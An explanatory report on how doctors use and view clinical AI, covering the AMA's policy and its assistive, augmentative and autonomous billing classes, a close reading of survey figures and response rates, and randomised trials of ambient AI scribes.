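# Doctors and Clinical AI: Use, Attitudes and the Positions of Medical Associations

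## What clinical AI does and who speaks for doctors

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or language models in patient care or related paperwork. Machine-learning programs learn patterns from large collections of past cases, such as scans that specialists have already labelled. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. Medical associations have been taking positions on such software for some years. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, passed its first policy on AI, which it prefers to call "augmented intelligence", in 2018, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*.

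### From drafting notes to acting alone

For doctors, the simplest use of clinical AI is note-taking. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Before signing it, the doctor can correct errors, such as a mention of a drug the patient never took. Other tools summarise research in response to a doctor's question, for example about a drug interaction or a rare disease. Summarising research and documenting care were the two most common uses that US doctors reported to the AMA in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

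Diagnostic software comes closer to what doctors regard as their own work. Some programs take a patient's symptoms and test results and list the diseases that might explain them. Others raise an alert when a patient's readings resemble those of earlier patients who deteriorated.

Programs that read images may mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or move a scan with a possible brain bleed to the front of the radiologist's queue. They make up most of the AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that 1,039 were on the FDA's list in December 2025, nearly 80% of the total. But the list is a poor guide to what doctors use. A hospital may own a product that nobody uses, and the list omits most AI scribes because they do not count as medical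 devices.

Other software acts alone. A camera in a primary care clinic photographs the retina, and a program reports whether the patient has signs of diabetic eye disease, without an eye specialist looking at the picture. Some insulin pumps go further and deliver doses that a program adjusts using readings from a glucose sensor.

A clinician reviews an assistive tool's output before anything happens to the patient, while autonomous AI reaches or carries out a clinical decision without that review. The same program can be either, depending on how it is used. Software that finds bleeding on brain scans is assistive if a radiologist reads each scan before anyone treats the patient, but autonomous if the hospital sends out its findings without a radiologist checking them.

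### The AMA's three classes

The AMA has its own, finer scale, which matters in practice because the AMA owns CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), the main set of billing codes US insurers use to pay for medical services. The panel that edits CPT revised the definitions in May 2026. The current text is the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, but the examples below come from the table in the earlier version, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025).

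The AMA calls software *assistive* if it supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification or drawing a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output and write the report. The AMA's example is an algorithm that checks an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart may be working poorly.

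Software is *augmentative* if it produces a number or category that differs in kind from its input. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. An example is software that estimates fractional flow reserve, which expresses how much a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. Cardiologists can measure this by threading a wire into the artery, but the software calculates it without one.

Software is *autonomous* if it derives such figures and also interprets them, with no physician involved at the time. Retinal imaging of the kind described above is the example. The AMA divides this class into three levels:

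- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician must accept or reject the recommendation.
- **Level II:** the software is about to act, and a physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for instance after an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts managing the patient's condition and continues unless a physician steps in.

"Autonomous" therefore implies less independence in the billing system than in ordinary speech. At Level I a doctor still decides how to act on the finding, and even at Level III the AMA expects physicians to review the software's performance over time. Richard Frank, a member of the CPT panel, said in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

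The line between assistive and augmentative software is blurry. The AMA lets assistive software report a "risk for" a disease but lists "risk scores" among augmentative outputs, and it isn't obvious which of these the ECG algorithm produces. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a blog post made up of reviews by two chatbots, raises this objection, and the AMA's own wording supports it. The classes also differ in how much work they require of the doctor. Until the revision, the AMA required a physician's interpretation and report for both. For augmentative software, it now treats the physician's work as typically part of another service, such as an office visit or surgical planning.

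In 2021, CPT contained one code with an AI class. The CPT Editorial Panel has now accepted 43, including some that take effect as late as 2028, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most new AI services enter under temporary codes, which let the AMA and insurers collect data on a service before it meets the evidence standard for a permanent code. Insurers don't have to pay for a service just because it has a code, but a company has a harder time selling its product without one.

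### Who speaks for doctors

No single organisation represents the medical profession, and the organisations that people quote on AI have quite different powers.

| Body | Whom it represents | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| National association (the AMA; the British Medical Association) | Doctors of all specialties who choose to join | Vote on policy, lobby, draft model bills, issue ethical guidance |
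| Specialty society (American College of Radiology; American Society of Anesthesiologists) | Doctors in one field | Write clinical guidelines, lobby, send delegates to the AMA |
| Royal college (the UK's Royal College of Radiologists) | Specialists in one field, mainly in Britain and the Commonwealth | Set training curricula and examinations, publish professional guidance |
| Trade union (the British Medical Association again; in the US, the Committee of Interns and Residents) | Doctors as employees | Bargain over pay and conditions, call strikes |
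| Licensing board (US state medical boards; the UK's General Medical Council) | The public | Grant, restrict and withdraw the right to practise |

Licensing boards do not speak for doctors, although doctors hold most of the seats on US state boards. They are the only bodies in the table that can end a doctor's career. Specialty societies and royal colleges cannot enforce their guidelines this way, but hospitals base their protocols on the guidelines, and courts consult them when judging whether a doctor was careless.

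Medical associations influence policy mostly through legislatures. In the United States, the states license doctors and set each profession's scope of practice, the tasks its members may legally perform. In an AMA survey of 64 medical societies, 89% named scope of practice as a top legislative priority for 2026, as Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *The state policy concerns keeping physicians up at night*. The AMA's *2025 Annual Report* credits the association and its partner societies with blocking more than 95 bills in one year that would have widened the scope of physician assistants, pharmacists, optometrists and others. The AMA also writes model bills, which are draft laws that sympathetic legislators can introduce in their own states. These methods predate clinical AI, but doctors can use them to restrict software as readily as they use them to restrict other professions.

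### How representative the AMA is

Most US doctors do not belong to the AMA. It had 322,123 members at the end of 2025, or 20% of the 1,612,618 physicians and medical students, according to the AMA's *Informational Reports (A-26)* (2026). Nearly half of all residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) are members. Excluding students lowers the overall share to about 18%, and excluding residents as well lowers it to about 14%.

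The AMA doesn't live mainly off its members' dues, as a guild might. Dues brought in $33 million of its $536 million revenue in 2025, according to its accounts, while the unit that sells coding books and licenses coding data contributed $267.5 million after its direct costs. Whether the AMA is protectionist is a separate question. In this debate, protectionism usually means opposing a rival service to protect members' income or status, beyond what patient safety warrants.

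The AMA's House of Delegates sets its policy and meets twice a year. Delegates must be AMA members. State medical associations, specialty societies, the medical services of the armed forces, and the AMA's own sections for groups such as students choose them, according to the AMA's *Delegates & federation societies*. The House had 733 seats allotted for its November 2025 meeting. It can claim to speak for more than the 20%, because state and specialty societies also have members who never joined the AMA. But the House is older and more senior than the AMA's membership. Students and residents make up 44% of AMA members and 14% of delegates and their alternates.

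A policy begins as a resolution from a delegation or a section, or as a report from the AMA's board or one of its councils. A reference committee hears arguments and makes a recommendation, and then the House votes. Delegates vote only on the clauses that begin "Resolved", so the preamble, where sponsors tend to put their most alarming claims, does not become policy. An adopted policy binds the AMA's staff and lobbyists, but not any doctor, hospital or state.

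Journalists sometimes report resolutions that a delegation has submitted but the House has not adopted. The AMA (2026) handbook for the June 2026 meeting listed one resolution entitled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence" and another on privacy in AI scribe software, a tool that most doctors would call a convenience. Their inclusion shows only that somebody proposed them. Specialties with a direct stake have their own votes in the House. The seating plan for that meeting gave eight regular delegates each to the American College of Radiology and the American Society of Anesthesiologists, and four to the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

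### Four things that pass for receptiveness

When people call doctors "receptive" or "resistant" to AI, they may be referring to any of four things. Awareness means knowing that the tools exist. Use means having worked with one, whether once or in every consultation. Favourable opinion means expecting AI to do more good than harm. Willingness to act on the output means being prepared to change a diagnosis or a dose because the software suggested it.

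A family doctor whose employer has installed an ambient scribe might use it with every patient and be glad to be rid of the typing, but close the same computer system's suggested diagnoses unread. She would count as an adopter in a survey of whether doctors use AI, but not in one of whether AI has ever changed their minds about a patient. She may be right both to use the scribe and to ignore the suggestions. Acting on whatever the software proposes is also a fault, which psychologists call automation bias, so a high score on the fourth measure is not good in itself.

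The measures also give different results in real surveys. In the AMA's 2024 poll, 66% of doctors said they used AI, but only 35% said their enthusiasm for it exceeded their concerns, according to the AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. Reporters also confuse the measures. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of doctors used AI in their practices in 2026, whereas Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* gives the same figure for "awareness or use".

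Doctors may object to one use of AI and not to another. In the 2026 survey, AuntMinnie reported, four in five doctors said they used AI themselves, but nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. That opposition could reflect concern for patients who misread a result or a wish to keep patients coming to the doctor, and the survey figure is consistent with both. The question therefore has three parts: whether doctors have resisted clinical AI, which kinds they have resisted, and whether safety, legal risk or income best explains their resistance.

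## What surveys show about doctors' use of AI and their views of it

Doctors viewed computer advice favourably more than forty years ago. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 doctors about consultation systems, programs that would take the facts of a case and suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Nearly half the doctors had no experience of computing, but on average they accepted 5.5 of the eight medical uses of computers on the questionnaire, which ranged from electronic records to programs standing in for doctors in areas that lacked them. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.4) than doctors in medical fields such as paediatrics (6.0).

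The doctors also rated what such a program ought to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45. Schwartz, whom Teach and Shortliffe cite, had voiced the suspicion in 1970 that doctors guard their own work, and two other answers bear on this. The doctors thought consultation systems were unlikely to reduce the need for specialists, but they also rated the requirement that the systems *should not* reduce it at 0.46. A doctor could want that to protect her income or because she thinks patients need specialists, and the ratings can't distinguish between these motives.

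Eighty-five of the 146 respondents had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, so they were probably keener on computing than most doctors. To check whether this affected the results, Teach and Shortliffe mailed the same questionnaire to 149 Stanford doctors who had not signed up, 61 of whom replied. The course group expected computing to have better effects on medical practice, but accepted no more of the eight uses than the others did. Later surveys are much larger, but most have no such check.

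### How the AMA reached 81%

The AMA polled doctors in August 2023, in November 2024 and again from mid-January to early February 2026. The latest round, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), had 1,692 respondents. The AMA gave them a list of 17 tasks that AI can do, such as summarising a patient's chart or translating, and asked which ones they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Doctors could tick all that applied, answer "none", or say they were unsure which ones their practice offered.

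| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | no such option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Doctors answering | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |
| Tasks on the list | 15 | 15 | 17 |

The 81% in the headlines includes the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers and so did not report using one. Without them, the figure is 72%. "Awareness or use" is therefore a better label for the 81% than "use", although it fits the unsure doctors poorly. In its press release, the AMA nevertheless described the 81% as more than double the 2023 figure of 38%.

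The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so everybody in the 38% had named a use. The matching figure for 2026 is 72%, which is 1.9 times as high. That is very fast growth, but it is "more than double" only if the 9% of doctors who were unsure in 2026 are also counted. The claim might still be true. Doctors who were unsure in 2023 had to guess or tick "none". If some guessed "yes", then 38% is a little too high and the real growth was steeper, but the survey data can't confirm this.

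Counting unsure doctors as users makes a bigger difference for 2024. The AMA (2025) described 66% of doctors as "stating they currently use" at least one of the tasks, and the AMA's news story announced a 78% rise since 2023. But that 66% included 18 percentage points from doctors who were unsure. Named use rose from 38% to 48%, or by about a quarter. On the AMA's headline figures, adoption rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2024, and growth then slowed to 15 points over the next interval, which was about equally long. Named use grew faster in the second interval, by 24 points compared with 10 in the first.

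Answers to another question in the 2024 questionnaire support the lower figure. 32% of doctors told the AMA they were certain they used clinical AI tools, and 25% were certain they used administrative ones. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 32% and 57% were certain they used at least one kind. That range includes the 48% who named a task but not the 66% figure.

Two further changes make the 2026 figure hard to compare with the earlier ones. The AMA added patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patient simulations to the list of uses, which gave doctors more chances to select one. It also included doctors who had not finished the questionnaire, whereas earlier rounds excluded them. Of the 1,692 participants, 350 did not answer the question on use. The share reporting a use was 72% among those who answered, but across all participants it would be 57% if none of the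 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. The AMA says that its changes to the questionnaire "limit strict comparability".

### What doctors use it for

Overall usage figures count a doctor who once used software to translate a leaflet the same as one who dictates every note to an ambient scribe, so figures for individual tasks are more informative about how doctors use AI.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
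|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

In 2023 only a minority of doctors used AI to look up research, but this is now its most common use. Use for help with diagnosis has grown far more slowly. The average number of tasks per doctor, counting doctors who use AI for none, rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, mostly because more doctors started using AI. Dividing by the share of doctors who named a use gives about 2.9 tasks per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026.

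Nearly all of this use is assistive. Translation is a partial exception, since a doctor who needs a translation usually cannot check it. Chatbots that answer patients directly are another. In 2024, 10% of doctors told the AMA that their practice used a chatbot for customer service, and 10% used AI to give patients health recommendations. The 2024 list had no item for software that makes a diagnosis or prescribes a drug by itself. A high score on the AMA's measure of use is therefore very weak evidence of how doctors would receive autonomous AI.

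The surveys also allow a rough check on doctors' forecasts of their own AI use. In November 2024, 55% expected to be using AI for visit notes and billing codes within a year, but fourteen months later 28% were. Part of the gap may come from the way the AMA asked. In 2026 it put the question about timing only to doctors who considered the task relevant to their practice. If it did so in 2024 too, the forecast amounts to about 44% of all doctors, which is still well above 28%. For research summaries, the same adjustment gives a forecast of 36%, and actual use was 39%. The difference may be that doctors can open a research tool in a browser themselves, while software that writes into the medical record generally needs the employer to buy and install it.

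### Opinion has moved less than use

In the AMA's 2023 survey, 65% of doctors thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* reports that 22% saw a definite advantage and 43% saw some. By 2026 the total had risen to 76%. The AMA also asked whether the growing use of AI made doctors feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more excited rose from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2026. Another 40% felt both equally in 2026, about the same as in 2023. That leaves about 23% who were more concerned, down from 29%.

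Reported use of AI nearly doubled, while the share of doctors enthusiastic about it grew by seven points. Many doctors now use AI without being enthusiastic about it, and some had little choice. If a hospital buys an AI scribe for all its doctors, use goes up whatever they think of it. In 2024, 29% of doctors told the AMA that they had no influence over technology decisions in their practice, up from 20% a year earlier.

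Asked about ten possible effects of AI, doctors most often expected it to help with efficiency at work (78%) and their ability to diagnose (74%). The share who expected it to relieve cognitive overload, the strain of keeping track of too much information, rose from 48% in 2024 to 64%. Patient privacy was the only item on which more doctors expected harm than benefit. When their institution provided the tool, 42% were somewhat or very concerned about privacy, compared with 71% when it did not.

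According to the AMA's press release, 88% of doctors are concerned about loss of skills, but that total includes the mildly concerned. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the two most worried answers about students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Perhaps trainees are at greater risk, because they may never learn a skill that an older doctor already has. That doesn't explain why doctors worry more about colleagues than about themselves, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. Doctors with under ten years in practice worried more about their own skills (35%) than those with over thirty (21%). Opinion polls can't show whether skills do decline, which has to be tested by experiment.

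In a question about burnout, the AMA asked doctors how AI might affect their wellbeing, and 70% chose "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks", almost as many as chose relief from paperwork (73%). This is only weak evidence against the idea that doctors want to hold on to their tasks, because a doctor may be glad to lose the dull ones and still fight to keep the well-paid ones, and the AMA did not ask which tasks they had in mind.

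### What doctors think of patients using AI

In 2026 the AMA asked doctors for the first time about their patients' use of AI. Thirty per cent believed most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it, and 29% had never heard a patient mention it. Seven in ten regarded patients' use of general chatbots for health information as positive or neutral.

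The doctors' views on patients using AI varied with the task. About two-thirds (68%) wanted patients to use it at least sometimes for questions about medicines and side effects, and 64% for general health questions. But 49% would never or only rarely want patients to use it for pathology results, and 46% for radiology reports and images.

These last two figures are the source of the widely repeated finding that nearly half of doctors "strongly oppose" patients using AI on such results. The AMA's own summary overstates the opposition by putting nearly half in the "never" group. The detailed chart shows 26% answering "never" for pathology and 25% for radiology; the rest of those opposed answered "rarely". About 31% wanted patients to use AI for these tasks sometimes or definitely. Doctors were also divided over second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan, where a chatbot competes with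 a doctor most directly: 40% were against and 37% in favour.

### What they want before adopting a tool

The AMA asked doctors about 21 conditions for adopting AI, and a majority rated 19 of them important. Because so many conditions were rated important, their ranking is more informative than the percentages. Validation of safety and effectiveness by a trusted body, with monitoring afterwards, was important to 88% of doctors, and assurances about data privacy to 86%. Fewer than half considered it important that leaders in their specialty recommended a tool (48%) or that other doctors they knew were using it (44%).

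Only 422 doctors answered the question about evidence, and each could choose two kinds. Half looked for peer-reviewed research, and 40% for US clinical trials. The 2024 list also included some conditions that protect the doctor as much as the patient. According to the AMA, 83% wanted their ordinary malpractice insurance to cover the tool, and 79% wanted a physician to oversee its introduction. These answers could reflect caution, self-interest or both. A doctor who would have to pay for the software's mistakes has good reason to want insurance, whether or not she fears for her job.

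In 2026, 55% of doctors also wanted to be consulted about AI tools, and another 30% wanted responsibility for introducing them. Training lagged behind use, and 27% had received none from any source. Among those who had received some, only 11% described it as "a lot". Nearly all (92%) wanted more, but training from the companies that make the tools was the least preferred of nine ways of delivering it.

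### The doctors who do not reply

Most doctors invited to take part in surveys do not answer, a weakness that rewording the questions cannot fix. A survey at a Boston hospital is a clear example because its published results include every number needed to calculate the response rate.

Faria, Goturi and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic relations in healthcare*, emailed a questionnaire to 2,444 physicians at a children's hospital between October 2024 and February 2025 and sent three follow-ups. They received 366 responses, 47 of them blank. Of the remaining 319 doctors, 208 (65.2%) had used generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images.

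Nothing is known about the other 2,125. Let *q* be the share of them who had used generative AI. The share among all 2,444 doctors is then

(208 + 2,125 × *q*) ÷ 2,444.

The true figure could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the doctors who did not reply had used it, to about 95%, if all of them had. If they were half as likely to have used it as those who did reply, the figure would be 37%. The conventional margin of error for 319 replies is about five percentage points either way, but it assumes a random sample of the hospital's doctors. These doctors chose to reply after reading an email that told them what the survey was about.

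Both extremes are very unlikely, and 65% may be close to the truth, but the reply rate alone is not enough to tell. Doctors who like AI may be readier to answer questions about it, which would make 65% too high, but doctors with a grievance against the software also have a motive to reply. The doctors on Teach and Shortliffe's computing course, who had good reason to be enthusiasts, were only somewhat more optimistic than their colleagues.

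Larger samples have the same problem. Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*, drew about 30,000 names at random from the UK medical register, but only 929 doctors, or 3%, completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample matched the register in age, gender, registration status and place of qualification. This weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI among doctors who are otherwise similar, and Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that those interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

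The AMA's report gives no count of invitations, so nobody can do the Boston sum for the 72%.

Some surveys report high response rates that leave out doctors who never opened the survey. *Generative AI in medicine* (Zehnder, Aasen-Hartz and colleagues, 2026) reports a 74% response rate from a survey emailed to members of the German society for orthopaedics and traumatology. That rate is 375 completed questionnaires out of 504 participants, and it excludes members who ignored the email. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of the British general practitioners (GPs) who opened the survey agreed to take part. About 25,600 GPs were active on the website used for recruitment, and 1,141 opened the survey. It closed after about a thousand replies, so it favoured doctors who respond quickly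 to an invitation and a £7.50 shopping voucher.

### Britain, Germany and Saudi Arabia

Some of American doctors' large lead in the national figures may be real, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted and when they asked.

In Britain, 29% of the doctors who answered a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues in the winter of 2023–24 had used some form of AI at work in the past year. The survey was done before Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants had fully reached the workplace, but it remains useful because the researchers asked separately about different kinds of software, which doctors valued for different reasons. Sixteen per cent had used generative AI and 16% had used diagnostic decision support, meaning software that identifies conditions or predicts risk. Use ranged from 11% in psychiatry to 48% in radiology. Among users of diagnostic software, 62% said it improved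 their clinical decisions and 45% reported a gain in productivity. Among users of generative AI, the figures were 19% and 62%.

Blease and colleagues have the best design for measuring change over time. They asked about a thousand British GPs the same questions in February 2024 and again in January 2025, recruiting through the same website both times. The share who had purposely used generative AI in clinical practice rose from 20% to 25%. Any recruitment bias probably affected both years similarly, so this modest increase is more trustworthy than either percentage. The 25% covers every clinical purpose, and the share using AI for any particular task is small. For example, 9% of all the GPs had used it to write up appointments and 7% to suggest possible diagnoses.

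Two months earlier, 48% of doctors in the AMA's survey had reported using AI for at least one task. The AMA asked about all kinds of AI and listed 15 tasks, whereas the British survey asked only about deliberate use of generative AI. A list also reminds doctors of uses they might otherwise forget. A GP whose software flags risky prescriptions might report using AI in the American survey but truthfully answer "no" in the British one.

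Eighty-five per cent of the GPs said that their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, and 3% said that it had forbidden them to. Only 5% had received training from an employer. The few GPs whose employers had forbidden the tools reported more use than the rest. They may have been defying the ban, or the employers may have imposed it because their doctors were already using the tools.

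*Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German survey in which 32% of 498 doctors used AI professionally and 95% were interested in it. The survey ran from February 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 61% of respondents worked in radiology, partly because the German Radiological Society had helped to distribute it. The results are therefore no guide to German doctors in general or to current use. Most respondents saw AI as assistive rather than autonomous: 90% saw it as an aid for medical staff, and 6% saw it as a sole decision maker. They held this view even though most were well disposed to AI and worked in radiology, the specialty most familiar with it.

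Zehnder and colleagues published their survey in September 2026 but conducted it in February and March 2024. Among doctors aged 45 or under, 73% had used ChatGPT, compared with 62% of older doctors. These percentages are high for the time because they include any past use of ChatGPT, for any purpose. The most common purposes were summarising texts, writing emails and translating, and most of the questionnaire was about writing scientific papers. The Boston figure is inflated in a similar way, since writing letters or emails was the most frequent use there too. An orthopaedic surgeon who has used a chatbot only to polish a conference invitation counts as an AI user in these surveys, even though he has not used AI in patient care.

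*Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhazmi, 2025) reports that 82% of 201 doctors in Saudi Arabia trusted AI recommendations, though only 25.9% had used AI in the previous year. Alhazmi recruited them through hospital posters and social media in early 2025. The study deserves little weight. Its introduction gives the same 25.9% figure for an earlier survey in Jeddah, so it is unclear whether the figure is a new result. Some of the sample may not have been doctors, since 19 respondents listed a diploma as their qualification and most of those 19 were aged 25 or younger.

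### Saying yes to a tool one does not have

The gap between trust and use in Saudi Arabia may not be real, but the evidence for a similar gap in the United States is stronger. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025) surveyed 941 doctors at teaching institutions, 59% of them residents. They asked the coordinators of 4,405 training programmes to pass on the questionnaire. Only 645 confirmed that they had, and nobody knows how many doctors received it. The paper came out in December 2025, but the replies date from January to November 2023.

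Most of the doctors (795) said that their workplace did not allow AI or that they didn't know whether it did. Of these, 651 (82%) said they would use it if they could, which is the study's headline result. The other 146 doctors worked where AI was allowed, and their answers receive much less attention. Seventy-seven of these doctors (53%) were using it.

The comparison is loose because the two groups may differ in specialty or in the tools available to them. Still, it suggests that doctors are more enthusiastic about hypothetical tools than about real ones. Respondents can imagine a tool that works, while a real one may be slow or wrong, or may require a separate login. Consistent with this, 81% of the doctors said that proof of success in practice would encourage them to use AI, and 73% said that better integration into their work would. The most common reservation, which 79% expressed,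 was that the software would make clinical errors.

### The newest surveys, and what they reveal about jobs and pay

The latest polls measure how often doctors use AI, which is more informative than whether they have ever used it. In November 2026 Doximity, a company that runs an online network for American doctors and offers them its own AI tools, reported that more than half of physicians now use AI every day. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a shift from paperwork towards clinical questions, above all searches of the medical literature. The doctors still worried about accuracy and the effect on trainees. In August, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) covered an earlier Doximity report that put daily or weekly use at over 65%.

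Doximity has a commercial interest in high numbers, and doctors who belong to an online network are probably more comfortable with software than those who do not. But its results show the same trend as the AMA's, including the rise in literature searches. In Boston two years earlier, Faria and colleagues found that 17% of respondents used generative AI daily or almost daily. The populations are too different to measure growth by comparing them, though only a very large bias would explain the whole gap.

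Surveys provide little evidence on whether concern about income shapes doctors' views of AI. Esnaashari and colleagues asked British doctors whether advances in AI made them worried about their job security. Fifteen per cent agreed and 67% disagreed, with little difference between users and non-users of AI. If fear for their livelihood were driving these doctors' views, one would expect more of them to report it, or at least those who avoid AI to report it more often. However, the evidence dates from early 2024 at the latest, and nearly all the software the doctors knew needed a doctor to use it. People also tend to understate motives that reflect badly on them, so the survey may have missed some of this concern.

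In Doximity's August report, some doctors said they should earn more if AI made them more efficient. For them, an assistive tool is a possible source of income, provided that their employer doesn't keep the gain. A system that sees patients without them doesn't offer that opportunity, and none of these surveys asked doctors how they would respond to such a system.

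## How doctors use AI tools in daily work

Hospital record systems log when clinicians open a note and how long they work on it, so researchers can compare what doctors say about ambient scribes with what they do. The logs cover only software that the employer has connected to its records, so when doctors consult a chatbot on their own phones, researchers have to rely on surveys or the chatbot company's figures.

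### From recording to signed note

At the University of California, San Francisco, a doctor who wants to use an AI scribe asks everyone in the room for consent, then starts recording on a smartphone (Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2026, *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*). At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the app sends a transcript to Microsoft's cloud when the recording stops. Within minutes, the doctor has a draft covering the patient's history, the examination, the results and the plan (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). The doctor then edits and signs it.

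An AI scribe uses two kinds of software. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text and labels the speakers, and a language model condenses the text into a draft note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) describes the scribe at Singapore General Hospital, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for the second step and can handle a conversation that switches between languages. Because the software works from sound, a doctor who finds a swollen gland has to say so aloud if she wants it in the draft.

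Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* that clinicians have found AI scribes writing "did" instead of "did not". Because of such errors, a scribe is an assistive tool only if the doctor reads the draft carefully.

### Two randomised trials

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran at the University of California, Los Angeles for two months from November 2024. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with the control group, Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5%. DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

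Those percentages are averages over all visits, including the majority in which doctors didn't use the scribe. If the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, and those notes were of ordinary length, Nabla cut writing time by about a third when doctors used it (9.5 ÷ 0.295 ≈ 32). The same calculation gives 5% for DAX.

Compared with the control group, both groups improved by nearly three points on a 10-to-50 scale measuring burnout and working conditions. The DAX doctors had saved almost no time, yet they improved as much as the Nabla doctors. Perhaps a scribe makes note-writing less tiring without making it much shorter. Doctors may also feel better because they received a new tool, and the trial had no dummy scribe to rule that out. Users of both products reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

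The other trial, described in Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. It included 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each was randomly assigned to get an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Median use was 71% of notes. Burnout fell by 20%, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56% without the scribe and 35% with it. Consultant360 reports that professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly.

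UW Health announced in *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that documentation time fell by 30 minutes per clinician per day. But in the trial's results, the 30 minutes was the reduction in work outside scheduled hours, and time spent in notes fell by 21 minutes. Afshar and Baumann then found that their method of adjusting the logs to an eight-hour day had produced some absurdly high readings. Without those readings, the reduction in note time was still about 20 minutes, but the reduction in after-hours work shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

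The Wisconsin clinicians used their scribe far more than the UCLA doctors did, probably in part because Afshar and Baumann admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the technology, completed the training, owned an Apple device and saw at least 20 patients a week.

### What happens when a whole hospital gets a scribe

Vanderbilt switched on its AI scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025, and about half (1,223) had tried it by the end of March. The Cleveland Clinic began its rollout that March. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which Clinic staff wrote jointly with the scribe's vendor, reports that 4,826 of 6,130 eligible clinicians (79%) have used the scribe at least once.

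The share of visits in which clinicians use an AI scribe seems to vary widely, but much of the variation comes from differences in whose visits researchers counted.

| Place and source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt (Wright and colleagues) | 20% | All clinic and emergency notes, including those by clinicians who never tried the scribe |
| UCLA (Lukac and colleagues) | 30–34% | Visits to doctors randomly assigned a scribe |
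| UCSF (Adler-Milstein and colleagues) | 59% | Visits to doctors who chose to adopt it |
| UK general practice (Derksen and colleagues) | 60% | Consultations, as current users estimated |
| Cleveland Clinic (Merlino and colleagues) | 70% | Visits to clinicians who had used it at least 50 times |
| Wisconsin (Afshar and Baumann) | 71% | Notes by willing trial participants (median) |

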